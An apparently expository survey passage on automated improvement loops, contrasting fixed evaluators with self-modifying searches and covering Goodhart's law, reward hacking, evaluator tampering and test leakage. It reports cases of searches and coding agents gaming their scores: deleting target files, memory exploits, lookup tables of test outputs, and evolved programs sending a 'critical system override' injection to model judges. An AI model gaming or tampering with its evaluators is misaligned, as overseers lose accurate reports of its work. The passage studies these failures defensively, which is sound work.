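# Optimizing products with a fixed evaluator versus optimizing the optimizer itself

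## The parts of an automated improvement loop

An automated improvement loop is a computer procedure that proposes versions of something, scores them, keeps the better ones and builds its next proposals from them. Engineers have used such loops for decades to design lenses, repair faulty programs and choose the settings of machine-learning models. Usually the loop changes only its product, but it can also change its own parts: the rule by which a model learns, the code that computes the score, or the software agent that writes the proposals. The most extreme case is recursive self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a system modifying itself, retaining the changes, and using the changed version both for its ordinary tasks and for further modifications.

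Anyone who sets up an automated improvement loop, or reviews one before it runs, has to decide what each part may read and change. A search for a sorting program is a small example that includes all the parts.

### A search for a sorting program

Suppose a team uses a computer to search for a program that sorts any list of numbers into ascending order. The search begins with a handful of random programs. In each round, a proposer copies the best programs so far and alters a few statements in each copy. A runner executes every new program on twenty shuffled lists. A scoring script computes the share of lists sorted correctly, a selection rule keeps the ten best programs, and the loop writes those programs and their scores to a file. The next round starts from that file.

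Each program here is a *candidate*, which is what a search proposes and scores. The *evaluator* is everything that turns a candidate into a score, including the script, the twenty lists and the file of results. The proposer and the selection rule make up the *search process*.

*Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) reports almost exactly this search. The score was the difference, at each position in the list, between the number the program had left there and the number that belonged there, so a perfectly sorted list scored zero. The evaluator also stopped any program that executed ten times as many statements as bubble sort, a simple and slow sorting method, would have needed. A stopping rule like this helps determine which programs survive.

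Zhou and colleagues divide a round into three functions, which generate a candidate, return it with feedback, and decide what the system retains. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) uses a finer division that is more useful for a reviewer: execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation. Propagation means supplying old versions and records to later rounds. A correctly computed score can be changed before the selection rule reads it. In the paper's opening example, a two-line edit replaces the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

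### The score and what it stands for

Write V(x) for how well a program x does what the team wants, the *true objective*, and E(x) for the score it gets. In the example V(x) is the share of all possible lists that x sorts correctly, and E(x) is the share of the twenty test lists. The team can compute E and can only estimate V. Call the gap between them ξ(x), so that

E(x) = V(x) + ξ(x).

A search that keeps candidates with high E keeps some because V is high and others because ξ is high, and E alone doesn't show which. If a thousand programs each sort 90% of lists correctly, each has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of passing all twenty tests, so about 120 get a perfect score. The selection rule picks from those 120, whose scores all overstate their accuracy. Selection alone causes this overestimate, without any program exploiting the tests. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's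 Curse* that even when every estimate is unbiased, one should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

Luck is the less serious half of the problem, because more tests shrink the errors it causes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who run evolutionary searches. In one, a group at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a buggy sorting program to GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolving them. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. E was perfect and V was practically zero, and a million more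 test lists would not have changed that.

Both are instances of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, two of which apply here. The lucky programs show the regressional kind, which requires only an imperfect correlation between measure and goal. The empty list shows the extremal kind, where optimization leaves the region in which the correlation held. When a program is an honest attempt at sorting, output that is in order is nearly always the input correctly sorted, and the people who wrote the tests had such programs in mind.

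The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the equation above, assuming that ξ is independent of V. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers weakens extremely slowly as selection tightens. If the errors are thick-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, and they are also more common than equally large values of V, the correlation can turn negative, and further selection does harm. For a score that correlates 0.99 with the goal, their approximation for normal errors allows selection down to about one candidate in fifty billion, but for thick-tailed errors they warn against keeping fewer than the top 14%. An exploitable bug in a scoring script looks much more like the thick-tailed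 case, since the errors it causes are rare among random programs but huge when they occur.

The independence assumption fails for the empty list, which combines the worst V with the largest ξ. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption, and in one outcome of its analysis the score stays informative throughout and the goal reaches its maximum. Goodhart's law is therefore a risk that does not affect every evaluator, but there is no general guarantee against it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that, over all policies that may act at random, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Over a finite set of such policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs exist, which is one reason it matters what a search can propose.

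More selection alone can make a proxy score less reliable. An early version of *SpecBench* (2026) followed coding agents as they repeatedly optimized programs, and counted how often the proxy score improved without a gain on the real task. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

### Hacking, tampering and leakage

*Reward hacking* means raising the score without serving the true objective. The empty list is a pure case because the scoring script ran as written, on the intended inputs.

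*Evaluator tampering* is reward hacking that changes the scoring code, its inputs or its recorded results. Lehman and colleagues also describe a case of this, from another GenProg experiment in which the score rewarded programs whose output came close to a target stored in text files. One candidate deleted the target files when it ran, which caused the test function to give perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines tampering as improper influence on the process that produces the reward, and excludes merely gaming a badly written reward function. It also separates tampering with the function from tampering with the information the function receives. This distinction matters for repairs because locking the scoring script doesn't stop a candidate from deleting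 the target files.

*Leakage* is the use of test data or answers that the candidate was not meant to see. A program that stored the twenty test lists with their sorted forms would score perfectly but could not sort any other list. Terms vary between sources. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and "grader gaming" for cases where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring.

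### Training, validation and held-out test data

Teams usually guard against lucky or memorized scores by splitting the data by purpose. The search may learn from *training data* in any way; in the example, the proposer might look at which lists a program got wrong. Scores on *validation data* determine which candidates to keep. The team keeps a *held-out test* out of the search and uses it only to check the final result. The loop as described uses the same twenty lists for training and validation, and the team would need, say, a thousand fresh lists for the held-out test.

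Whether data are held-out depends on how people use them. If the team tests five finished programs on its thousand lists and ships the best one, those lists have become validation data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that when a model is chosen for its low test error, that error underestimates the model's true error, sometimes substantially. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) found a way to reuse held-out data many times with a provable limit on overfitting, but it requires an algorithm that controls the answers analysts get from the data.

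Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice than theory predicts. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that researchers put their test sets online and competed on them for years. For the image-recognition models of the 2010s, absolute scores did not carry over to new datasets, but the rankings of models largely did. Selecting candidates requires only the ranking, so a loop can keep picking good ones even while it overstates how good they are. Hardt doubts that rankings are as stable for language models, whose training data nobody fully controls.

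A held-out test checks whether E holds up on new cases, but it cannot detect that E fails to measure V. The empty-list program would also score perfectly on a thousand fresh lists, because the same script would mark them. Detecting this failure requires a different criterion or a person who looks at the output.

### What "fixed" can mean

People who call an evaluator fixed may mean that its criterion stays the same from round to round, that the search cannot write to the scoring code and its files, or that the search cannot read the test data. Any of these can hold while another fails. When the GenProg candidate deleted the target files, the criterion had not changed, but the files were writable. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to work out which records in a telecom dataset belonged to the same customer. The agent could not touch the scorer, which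 ran in isolation, but it found the hidden answers in a public repository, submitted groupings derived from them and received full marks.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) supports the separation with scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks. Scoring with a protected copy of the code stopped all the tampering but none of the leakage, while denying access to the test data stopped all the leakage but none of the tampering.

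The term *fixed evaluator* is clearest when it means an evaluator that the search cannot edit and whose criterion stays the same throughout the search. Whether the search can read the evaluator should be stated separately. Fixing an evaluator or hiding it from the search does not make its criterion a good one. Zheng and colleagues examined six standard ways of isolating an evaluation, and none reduced the cases in which the scorer accepted work that failed to serve the task's purpose.

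### Four arrangements

In the sorting example the search runs over products:

choose x to maximize E(x).

A search can instead run over settings or learning rules. Let θ stand for the settings of the sorting search, such as how many statements the proposer alters at a time, and let L(θ, d) be the program that a complete search with those settings produces for problem d. The problems might be sorting, merging two lists and removing duplicates, each with its own score. Then the task is to

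choose θ to maximize the average over d of E(L(θ, d)).

The *inner loop* is the search that solves one problem, and the *outer loop* compares whole inner loops. Adding the outer loop multiplies the optimization pressure on the evaluator, even though the evaluator still scores the same kind of output. If the outer loop tries a hundred settings and each inner search scores a thousand sorting programs, the evaluator scores a hundred thousand programs on the same twenty lists.

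An agent can also produce its own successor. Write a for the agent and a(a) for the edited version it returns when it works on itself:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(aₜ) if E(aₜ(aₜ)) > E(aₜ); otherwise aₜ₊₁ = aₜ.

When a is an agent built on a language model, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a pair: the model's parameters and the surrounding code, prompts, memory and tools, commonly called the *harness*. *Self-modification* means editing either one and continuing the work with the edited version. Here E usually scores how well the agent does its tasks, while V should include how good its later successors will be, because an agent that programs better is not necessarily better at designing programming agents. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines the loop as recursive when a retained change alters how the next improvement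 is made. By this definition, a loop that keeps producing better sorting programs with the same proposer is not recursive.

Finally, the evaluator itself can change, by some rule J that uses the results so far:

choose xₜ to maximize Eₜ(x), then set Eₜ₊₁ = J(Eₜ, results).

There are good reasons to let E change. When GenProg exploited loopholes in its scoring, its users corrected the scoring or forbade certain behaviors, which changed E with people in the role of J. But scores from different versions of E are not comparable, so a 0.90 under one version and a 0.95 under a later one do not show progress. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats the thing that improves and the source of the feedback as independent dimensions, so a changing evaluator can accompany any of the other arrangements, and the level at which a search operates does not determine how it can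 affect its own score.

### The reviewer's inventory

For each part of a loop, a reviewer can ask who can read it, who can change it, and whether a change carries into later rounds. The table gives the answers for the sorting search, assuming that candidates run in the folder that holds the test lists, the expected outputs, the results file and the scoring script. Candidates can read the scoring script but not edit it. They can't access the proposer, the selection rule or the runner, which are kept elsewhere.

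| Part | Who can read it | Who can change it | Does a change carry into later rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate program | Proposer, runner, team | Proposer | Yes, if the selection rule keeps the program |
| Proposer and selection rule | Team | Team | Yes |
| Runner and its time limit | Team | Team | Yes |
| Scoring script | Running candidates, team | Team | Yes |
| Test lists and expected outputs | Scoring script, running candidates, team | Running candidates, team | Yes, until someone restores the files |
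| File of results | Proposer, selection rule, running candidates, team | The loop, running candidates, team | Yes; the next round starts from it |
| Held-out lists | Team | Team | No; no round uses them |

The problem is in the rows for the expected outputs and the results file, where a running candidate can make lasting changes. One candidate made such a change by deleting the target files, and other candidates not descended from it got perfect scores because they shared a folder with it. This is why the last column has to cover every part of the loop and not just the candidates' code. The inventory would also miss the empty-list bug, since that bug needs no access to anything.

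As the search moves from sorting programs to learning rules and then to agents that rewrite themselves, three things tend to increase together: the level of the search, its access to the evaluator, and how much each round passes on to the next. Any of them could make the loop riskier. If level is the cause, an outer loop should go wrong more often than an inner one even when both have the same access to the evaluator and pass on equally little. If access is the cause, a simple program search that can modify its scorer should be worse than a self-modifying agent that cannot. Wang and colleagues make the case for inheritance, arguing that self-improving agents differ from a model that cheats once because later versions keep the altered parts, so failures can accumulate. If they are right, an exploit that does little harm in a loop that resets after every round should do a great deal in a loop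 that keeps its changes. Both gaming and tampering occurred in GenProg, which searches at the lowest level, so neither requires a high level. It is harder to tell whether a high level adds a danger of its own, and the useful comparisons are between loops that differ in only one of these three respects.

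## Setting a fixed evaluator for a search over programs

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program that meets a stated requirement. The search for a sorting program and GenProg's repairs are both examples. People write the evaluator before the search starts, and the search changes only the program. Such a search usually leaves behind only its product, so it shows how much can go wrong even without searching at a higher level or letting changes carry over.

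GenProg and the sorting search copy and alter statements more or less at random, and most of their edits break the program. Newer systems use a language model to write the edits. The edited programs usually run, and there is often a reason for each edit, so the search can work on much longer programs.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind built FunSearch in 2023. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as the first demonstration that functions written by a language model could help discover provably correct knowledge about an open scientific problem. The problem was to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of points whose n coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges.

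The FunSearch researchers wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They kept everything fixed except the function that assigns the priorities. In each round, a language model received some of the best versions of that function and wrote a new one. The evaluator ran the whole program and returned the size of the resulting set. A store of programs kept the new version for later rounds. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

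The frozen code makes this evaluator very hard to exploit. It never adds a point that completes a line, so even an absurd priority function produces a valid but small cap set. As long as the function can't access anything outside the calculation, the score can rise only if the cap set gets larger, which is what the researchers wanted.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of outputs from its language model. AlphaEvolve edits files of hundreds of lines in any language and needs only thousands of outputs. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and the rest of the file stays fixed. The user also supplies a function called *evaluate*, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores.

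In each round, the controller draws a parent program from the store, along with other good programs as inspiration. It puts the programs and their scores into a prompt with instructions and any background the user supplies, such as equations or papers. A language model replies with edits, each pairing a piece of existing code with its replacement. Novikov and colleagues used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate more ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. The controller applies the edits, *evaluate* scores the new program, and promising programs go into the store. To save computing time, the user can order the tests from easy to hard, so that only programs that do well on the easy tests reach the hard ones.

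The store of programs has to hold more than the current highest scorers, or the search soon produces only variations on one idea. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only high-ranking correct programs go back into the store. The search can maintain variety by keeping separate populations, called islands, or by using MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best of each length.

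The user's markers limit which code the model can edit, but not what that code can do when it runs. In Novikov and colleagues' example, *evaluate* is in the same file as the marked blocks, but outside them. Unless the user also isolates the running program, a candidate could tamper with files that the scoring code reads, as happened with GenProg.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. A computer can check the new method exactly. The 48 products, added up with fixed coefficients, must reproduce the textbook formula for each of the 16 output entries, which amounts to 4,096 equations between numbers.

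In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. When they only wanted a good object, such as an arrangement of points, they usually had AlphaEvolve evolve search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, and that object's score became the program's score. AlphaEvolve thus ran an outer search over programs that each ran an inner search. In this setup, one compute-intensive call to a language model can start a search that goes through millions of objects with little compute, and any of those objects might exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

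### What each kind of evaluator leaves unchecked

If the team wants an object, such as a multiplication scheme or a set of points, the program that found it is disposable, and one good check of the object shows whether it is valid. But when the goal is the program itself, test runs can cover only a sample of the possible inputs, and the program must also work on those nobody has tried.

| Evaluator | What a top score establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
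|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The stated theorem holds in every case | Whether the statement is the one people meant |
| Exact check | This object has the required property | Whether the property is the right one, and whether a better object exists |
| Numerical check | The property holds at the sampled points, up to rounding | Whatever happens between the points or below the tolerance |
| Finite tests | The program gave the expected output on these inputs | All other inputs, and any requirement without a test |
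| Simulation | The design works in the simulator | Whatever the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Model judge | The judge approved the output | Whether the judge was right, and whether the output manipulated it |

Georgiev and colleagues went from tests to a formal proof in their work on Kakeya sets over finite fields. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote general constructions, which the evaluator measured on many large primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then derived a formula for the size of a set and a proof, and the researchers compared the formula with the measured sizes. For one construction in three dimensions, another Google system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there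 was no exact formula to compare with the measurements, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

Numerical checks are faster, and a short mathematical argument can sometimes turn an approximate result into a proof. The kissing problem is to find the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Its evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic often keeps this sum from reaching exactly zero, but once it fell below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could prove that an exact arrangement existed.

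Without an argument of this kind, a numerical score is an estimate. Georgiev and colleagues also looked for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84 but can guarantee only 1.81, which is still above their estimate of 1.77 for the best earlier design. Exact checks, however, can restrict the search. Rounding errors make it impossible to tell reliably whether a point lies on a line, so for one problem the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This excludes some arrangements that might have been better.

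When an evaluator uses a finite set of tests, the search finds programs that pass those tests, even if the prompt requires more. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for one square in each row and column. The prompt called for a program that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but one that the researchers plotted performed inconsistently for other values of n. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a general program, they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small n, and found that programs generalized better with less data.

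Simulators introduce faults of their own. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt, in the 1990s, evolved systems for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Some applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, so they received a perfect score for what would have been a disastrous landing. Gains found in simulation therefore need to be confirmed in use. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling method AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

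A model judge can grade qualities that are hard to define in code. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program's simplicity, which a language model can assess to provide an extra score or a reason to reject the program. But a candidate's text can also sway the judge that reads it.

### Exploits and their causes

GenProg's empty list passed because the test was weak, and GenProg could delete the target files because it had write access to them. Access to the correct answers also caused trouble in the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Users who ran the kernels soon found that some of the speedups were false. One kernel passed its correctness check only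 when the reference version ran first, apparently because it picked up memory that still held the reference's answer. Sakana acknowledged that a memory exploit had let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases and that the system had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana then tightened the evaluation.

A kernel can also be useless without such a bug. The early version of *SpecBench* timed kernels on their own and then as part of training a whole model. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster alone but did not speed up training. An agent can get this result by switching off gradient calculation, which training needs, or by handling only the input sizes that appear in the test. The figure probably includes some legitimate kernels whose gains were too small to show in a full training run.

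Numerical approximation caused the failure in the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted. It asks for a function f that makes

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx

as large as possible relative to (∫ |f(x)| dx)². AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. If the two integrals use different sample points, for example, a function can be large at one set of points and small at the other. The researchers hadn't yet thought of evolving search programs, so this exploit owed nothing to searching at a higher level.

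They write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. This closes the loophole because the integrals become sums. The first integral is linear in t between multiples of the step width, so if the width divides 1 evenly, the evaluator can find the exact minimum by checking finitely many values of t.

The scoring rule can contain a mathematical error. In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues wanted graphs with as few triangles as possible for every density of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs at a time. The evaluator plotted each graph's triangle density against its edge density, joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. But the true minimum triangle density follows a chain of arcs that bulge upward, and a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below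 it, through combinations that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible.

The researchers noticed the mistake because Alexander Razborov had already solved this problem, and AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than his proven minimum. They replaced the straight lines with a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. Removing edges can't create triangles, and adding edges can't create them faster than that slope allows, so the new lines never fall below the true limit. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged to the known answer. An open problem would have had no proven minimum to compare against, which is a good reason to try a new evaluator on a solved problem first. AlphaEvolve exploited the mistake even though the researchers had told it only to produce lists of numbers, without saying what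 they were for, so hiding the purpose of a score seems to offer little protection.

Georgiev and colleagues also used language models as part of the evaluator in one experiment. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that questions three guards in front of three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one answers truthfully only about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models couldn't reliably answer its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs manipulated the guards. The final one sent a prompt stating that "a critical system override is now in effect" and ordering the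 guard to tell the truth, and it won the full $110.

The logic of the honest strategy was already perfect, and it lost points only because the guards made mistakes. An unreliable judge can therefore let exploits through and, by marking down honest work, also make an exploit the best way to raise the score. In a related game, a language model answered questions about a hidden function and was told not to reveal it. Candidates found phrasings that made the model give the function away, and the best candidates were the ones that did this fastest. The researchers then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no", which seemed to work better, although many of its answers were still wrong.

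### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

For large programs the evaluator is usually a set of tests, and SpecBench measures how much passing them proves. It consists of 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests combine the features. On the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. A reference program passes both sets, so each task is possible. The measure is the gap

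Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every task length, but the gap grew as tasks got longer. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21. SpecBench attributes the growth to the number of possible feature interactions, which increases much faster than the number of single-feature tests.

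More search did not close the gap. SpecBench compares a tree search called AIDE, a single chain of revisions, and a chain that keeps the best version so far. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three. Keeping the best version produced the largest gap for OpenAI's Codex, and tree search produced the largest gap for the open-source agent OpenCode. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst cases often got worse with more steps.

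The most blatant exploit appeared when Codex worked on a C compiler. At one point the search had a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another candidate ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table because its visible score was higher.

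Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. SpecBench counts the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because weaker models have larger gaps and some of that must be lack of skill. The visible score is misleading in either case, but the two causes need different remedies. When the visible tests also combined features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, presumably because the agents could do the work once it counted toward the score. For the C compiler, however, the gap grew by 25 points.

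Close human supervision doesn't remove the problem either. A Claude model wrote Claude's C Compiler, a program of 186,000 lines, under continuous supervision. The compiler passes a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, yet on SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The 14.5-point gap is much smaller than the median of 55 points for AIDE's agents on the same task. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. The standard suite checks only that valid programs run correctly.

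### Finding and repairing an exploit

An exploit usually depends on the details of one evaluator, so a second evaluator that works differently has a good chance of exposing it. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated areas with a geometry library and checked them by sampling points. For a problem about the size of polynomials on a circle, they retested the final results on a finer set of points. The false CUDA kernel failed when someone ran it before the reference instead of after.

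The second check is often slower, so the team has to decide when to run it. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues had a fast evaluator, which they call leaky, that used floating-point arithmetic, and a slow, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Running the slow one only on the final winner would protect the result, but by then the search may have used its budget on an exploit and passed over legitimate candidates, as AIDE did with the real compiler. Running the slow check on every candidate that is about to become the new best is safer, and there are usually few enough of those to make this practical.

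Hidden tests are most useful when they differ in kind from the visible ones. More tests of single features would have caught the lookup table, but not the database whose features failed when used together or the compiler that accepted invalid code.

Reading the winning program can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. A reader can easily tell a table of stored outputs from a compiler, and AlphaEvolve's notes on the guard puzzle included a proposal for "prompt injection", which means text that overrides a model's instructions. But Georgiev and colleagues say their evolved search programs are hard to interpret. This matters less when the product is an object they can check on its own.

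Asking the agent to look for its own exploits is less dependable. In the early version of SpecBench, some agents reviewed their work for signs of reward hacking whenever the score reached a new best. This reduced the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

All this can take much longer than writing the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints needed to guide it toward valid solutions. An evaluator that stays fixed during each run may therefore change many times between runs, and each change requires rescoring the old candidates.

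### When an exploit spreads beyond one product

Most of these exploits affected only the product that contained them. The team could discard the candidate, correct the evaluator and start again with the same language model and selection rule. Exploiting an integral in one problem did not make AlphaEvolve more likely to exploit the evaluator in the next.

An exploit can spread within a run because a high score gets a program into the store, where it can become the parent of new programs and an example in later prompts. Evolving search programs adds another risk in the setup used by Georgiev and colleagues, who start each new program from the best object so far and score it on whether it improves that object. If an invalid object received an impossible score, no later program could beat it with a valid one. The team would then have to clear the store as well as correct the evaluator.

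AlphaEvolve has an option to change part of its own search process as well as the product. The language model can suggest instructions for the prompts, and the system evolves these in a separate store. If some instructions happened to encourage an exploit, their success could keep them in use, and they could then affect programs that don't descend from the one that first used the exploit.

Finally, a product that exploits a flaw in its evaluator can affect other work that depends on it. A faulty compiler affects every program that people build with it, and more people can now produce such software. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has announced the general release of AlphaEvolve on Google's cloud service, and the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. A product can also affect the search that made it. One of AlphaEvolve's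 kernels sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's edits.

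## Limiting overfitting when the search covers model designs and settings

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, uses a search to make choices that an engineer would otherwise make by hand. The most familiar kind is hyperparameter search. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The search trains a model with each combination of settings it tries, scores the model on validation data and keeps the best combination. Random search picks combinations at random, while Bayesian optimization uses earlier scores to predict which combination is worth trying next.

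Each candidate in such a search is a model design with its training settings, so the search affects how a model learns. But it can't edit the evaluator, and choosing a learning rate or layer size gives it little opportunity to exploit a bug in the scoring code. The main danger is that luck inflates some scores, as it did in the sorting example. The search then overfits by picking settings that suit the particular validation items but do worse on new ones.

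### From settings to learning algorithms

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) extended the search to the design of the network itself. A small neural network, the controller, generated image classifiers layer by layer, setting the size and number of filters in each layer. The evaluator trained each classifier on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 validation images. An update rule then made the controller more likely to repeat choices from designs that scored above the recent average. After 12,800 designs, the researchers took the best one, tuned a few remaining settings and only then computed its test error, which was 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier model of a similar type. The search occupied 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks, according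 to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), and researchers soon found methods that needed much less computation.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) uses evolutionary search to build whole learning algorithms from 65 basic mathematical operations, starting with empty programs. In each candidate, *Setup* prepares the memory, *Predict* produces an answer for one example, and *Learn* adjusts the memory using the correct label. The evaluator alternates *Predict* and *Learn* on the training examples, then runs only *Predict* on the validation examples. Validation labels never enter the candidate's memory, and the operations can't access files, so a candidate can't copy the answers or tamper with the scoring.

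The variety of tasks in the evaluator determined what evolved. In one experiment, randomly generated "teacher" networks supplied the labels. With a single teacher, the winning program contained that teacher's weights, but with 100 teachers, each needing different weights, evolution produced backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

For a harder test, Real and colleagues made 45 tasks by pairing the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used 36 pairs for the search and the other nine to choose among its results, and held back the official test images until the end. The best algorithm reached 84.06% on those images, against 82.22% for a simple hand-designed neural network. It used different weights in validation than in training, switching once the evaluator stopped calling *Learn*. The validation weights were the sum of all its earlier weights, which is similar to a standard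 technique. Although the algorithm behaved differently under test, the benefit would carry over to ordinary use, because anyone using the finished model would also call only *Predict*.

The evolved algorithms did overfit in one respect. Sometimes a formula happened to produce a good learning rate on the search tasks but a poor one elsewhere. The researchers had to find these formulas by reading the code, then replace them with tunable constants.

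A team can also give this work to a language-model agent. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared nine methods on autoresearch, a task from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. When the search was limited to a fixed list of settings, classical methods beat the agents, even those built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The best result came from a hybrid that shares a classical optimizer's internal state with a language model.

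Agents do better than AutoML tools when the task calls for choices that nobody listed in advance. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tested both on monitoring the condition of machines. Two AutoML tools, AutoGluon and FLAML, scored 11.6 and 13.5 overall, well below agents using frontier models. On four of the hardest datasets, the tools scored below 15, while Astra, an OpenAI model, scored between 21 and 100.

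### How much luck adds when trials are independent

Suppose that every candidate has a true accuracy of 0.80 and that the evaluator scores each one on n = 1,000 validation items. Each item contributes a 1 or a 0, with variance 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The score is the average of the 1,000 results, so its standard error is

√(0.16 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126.

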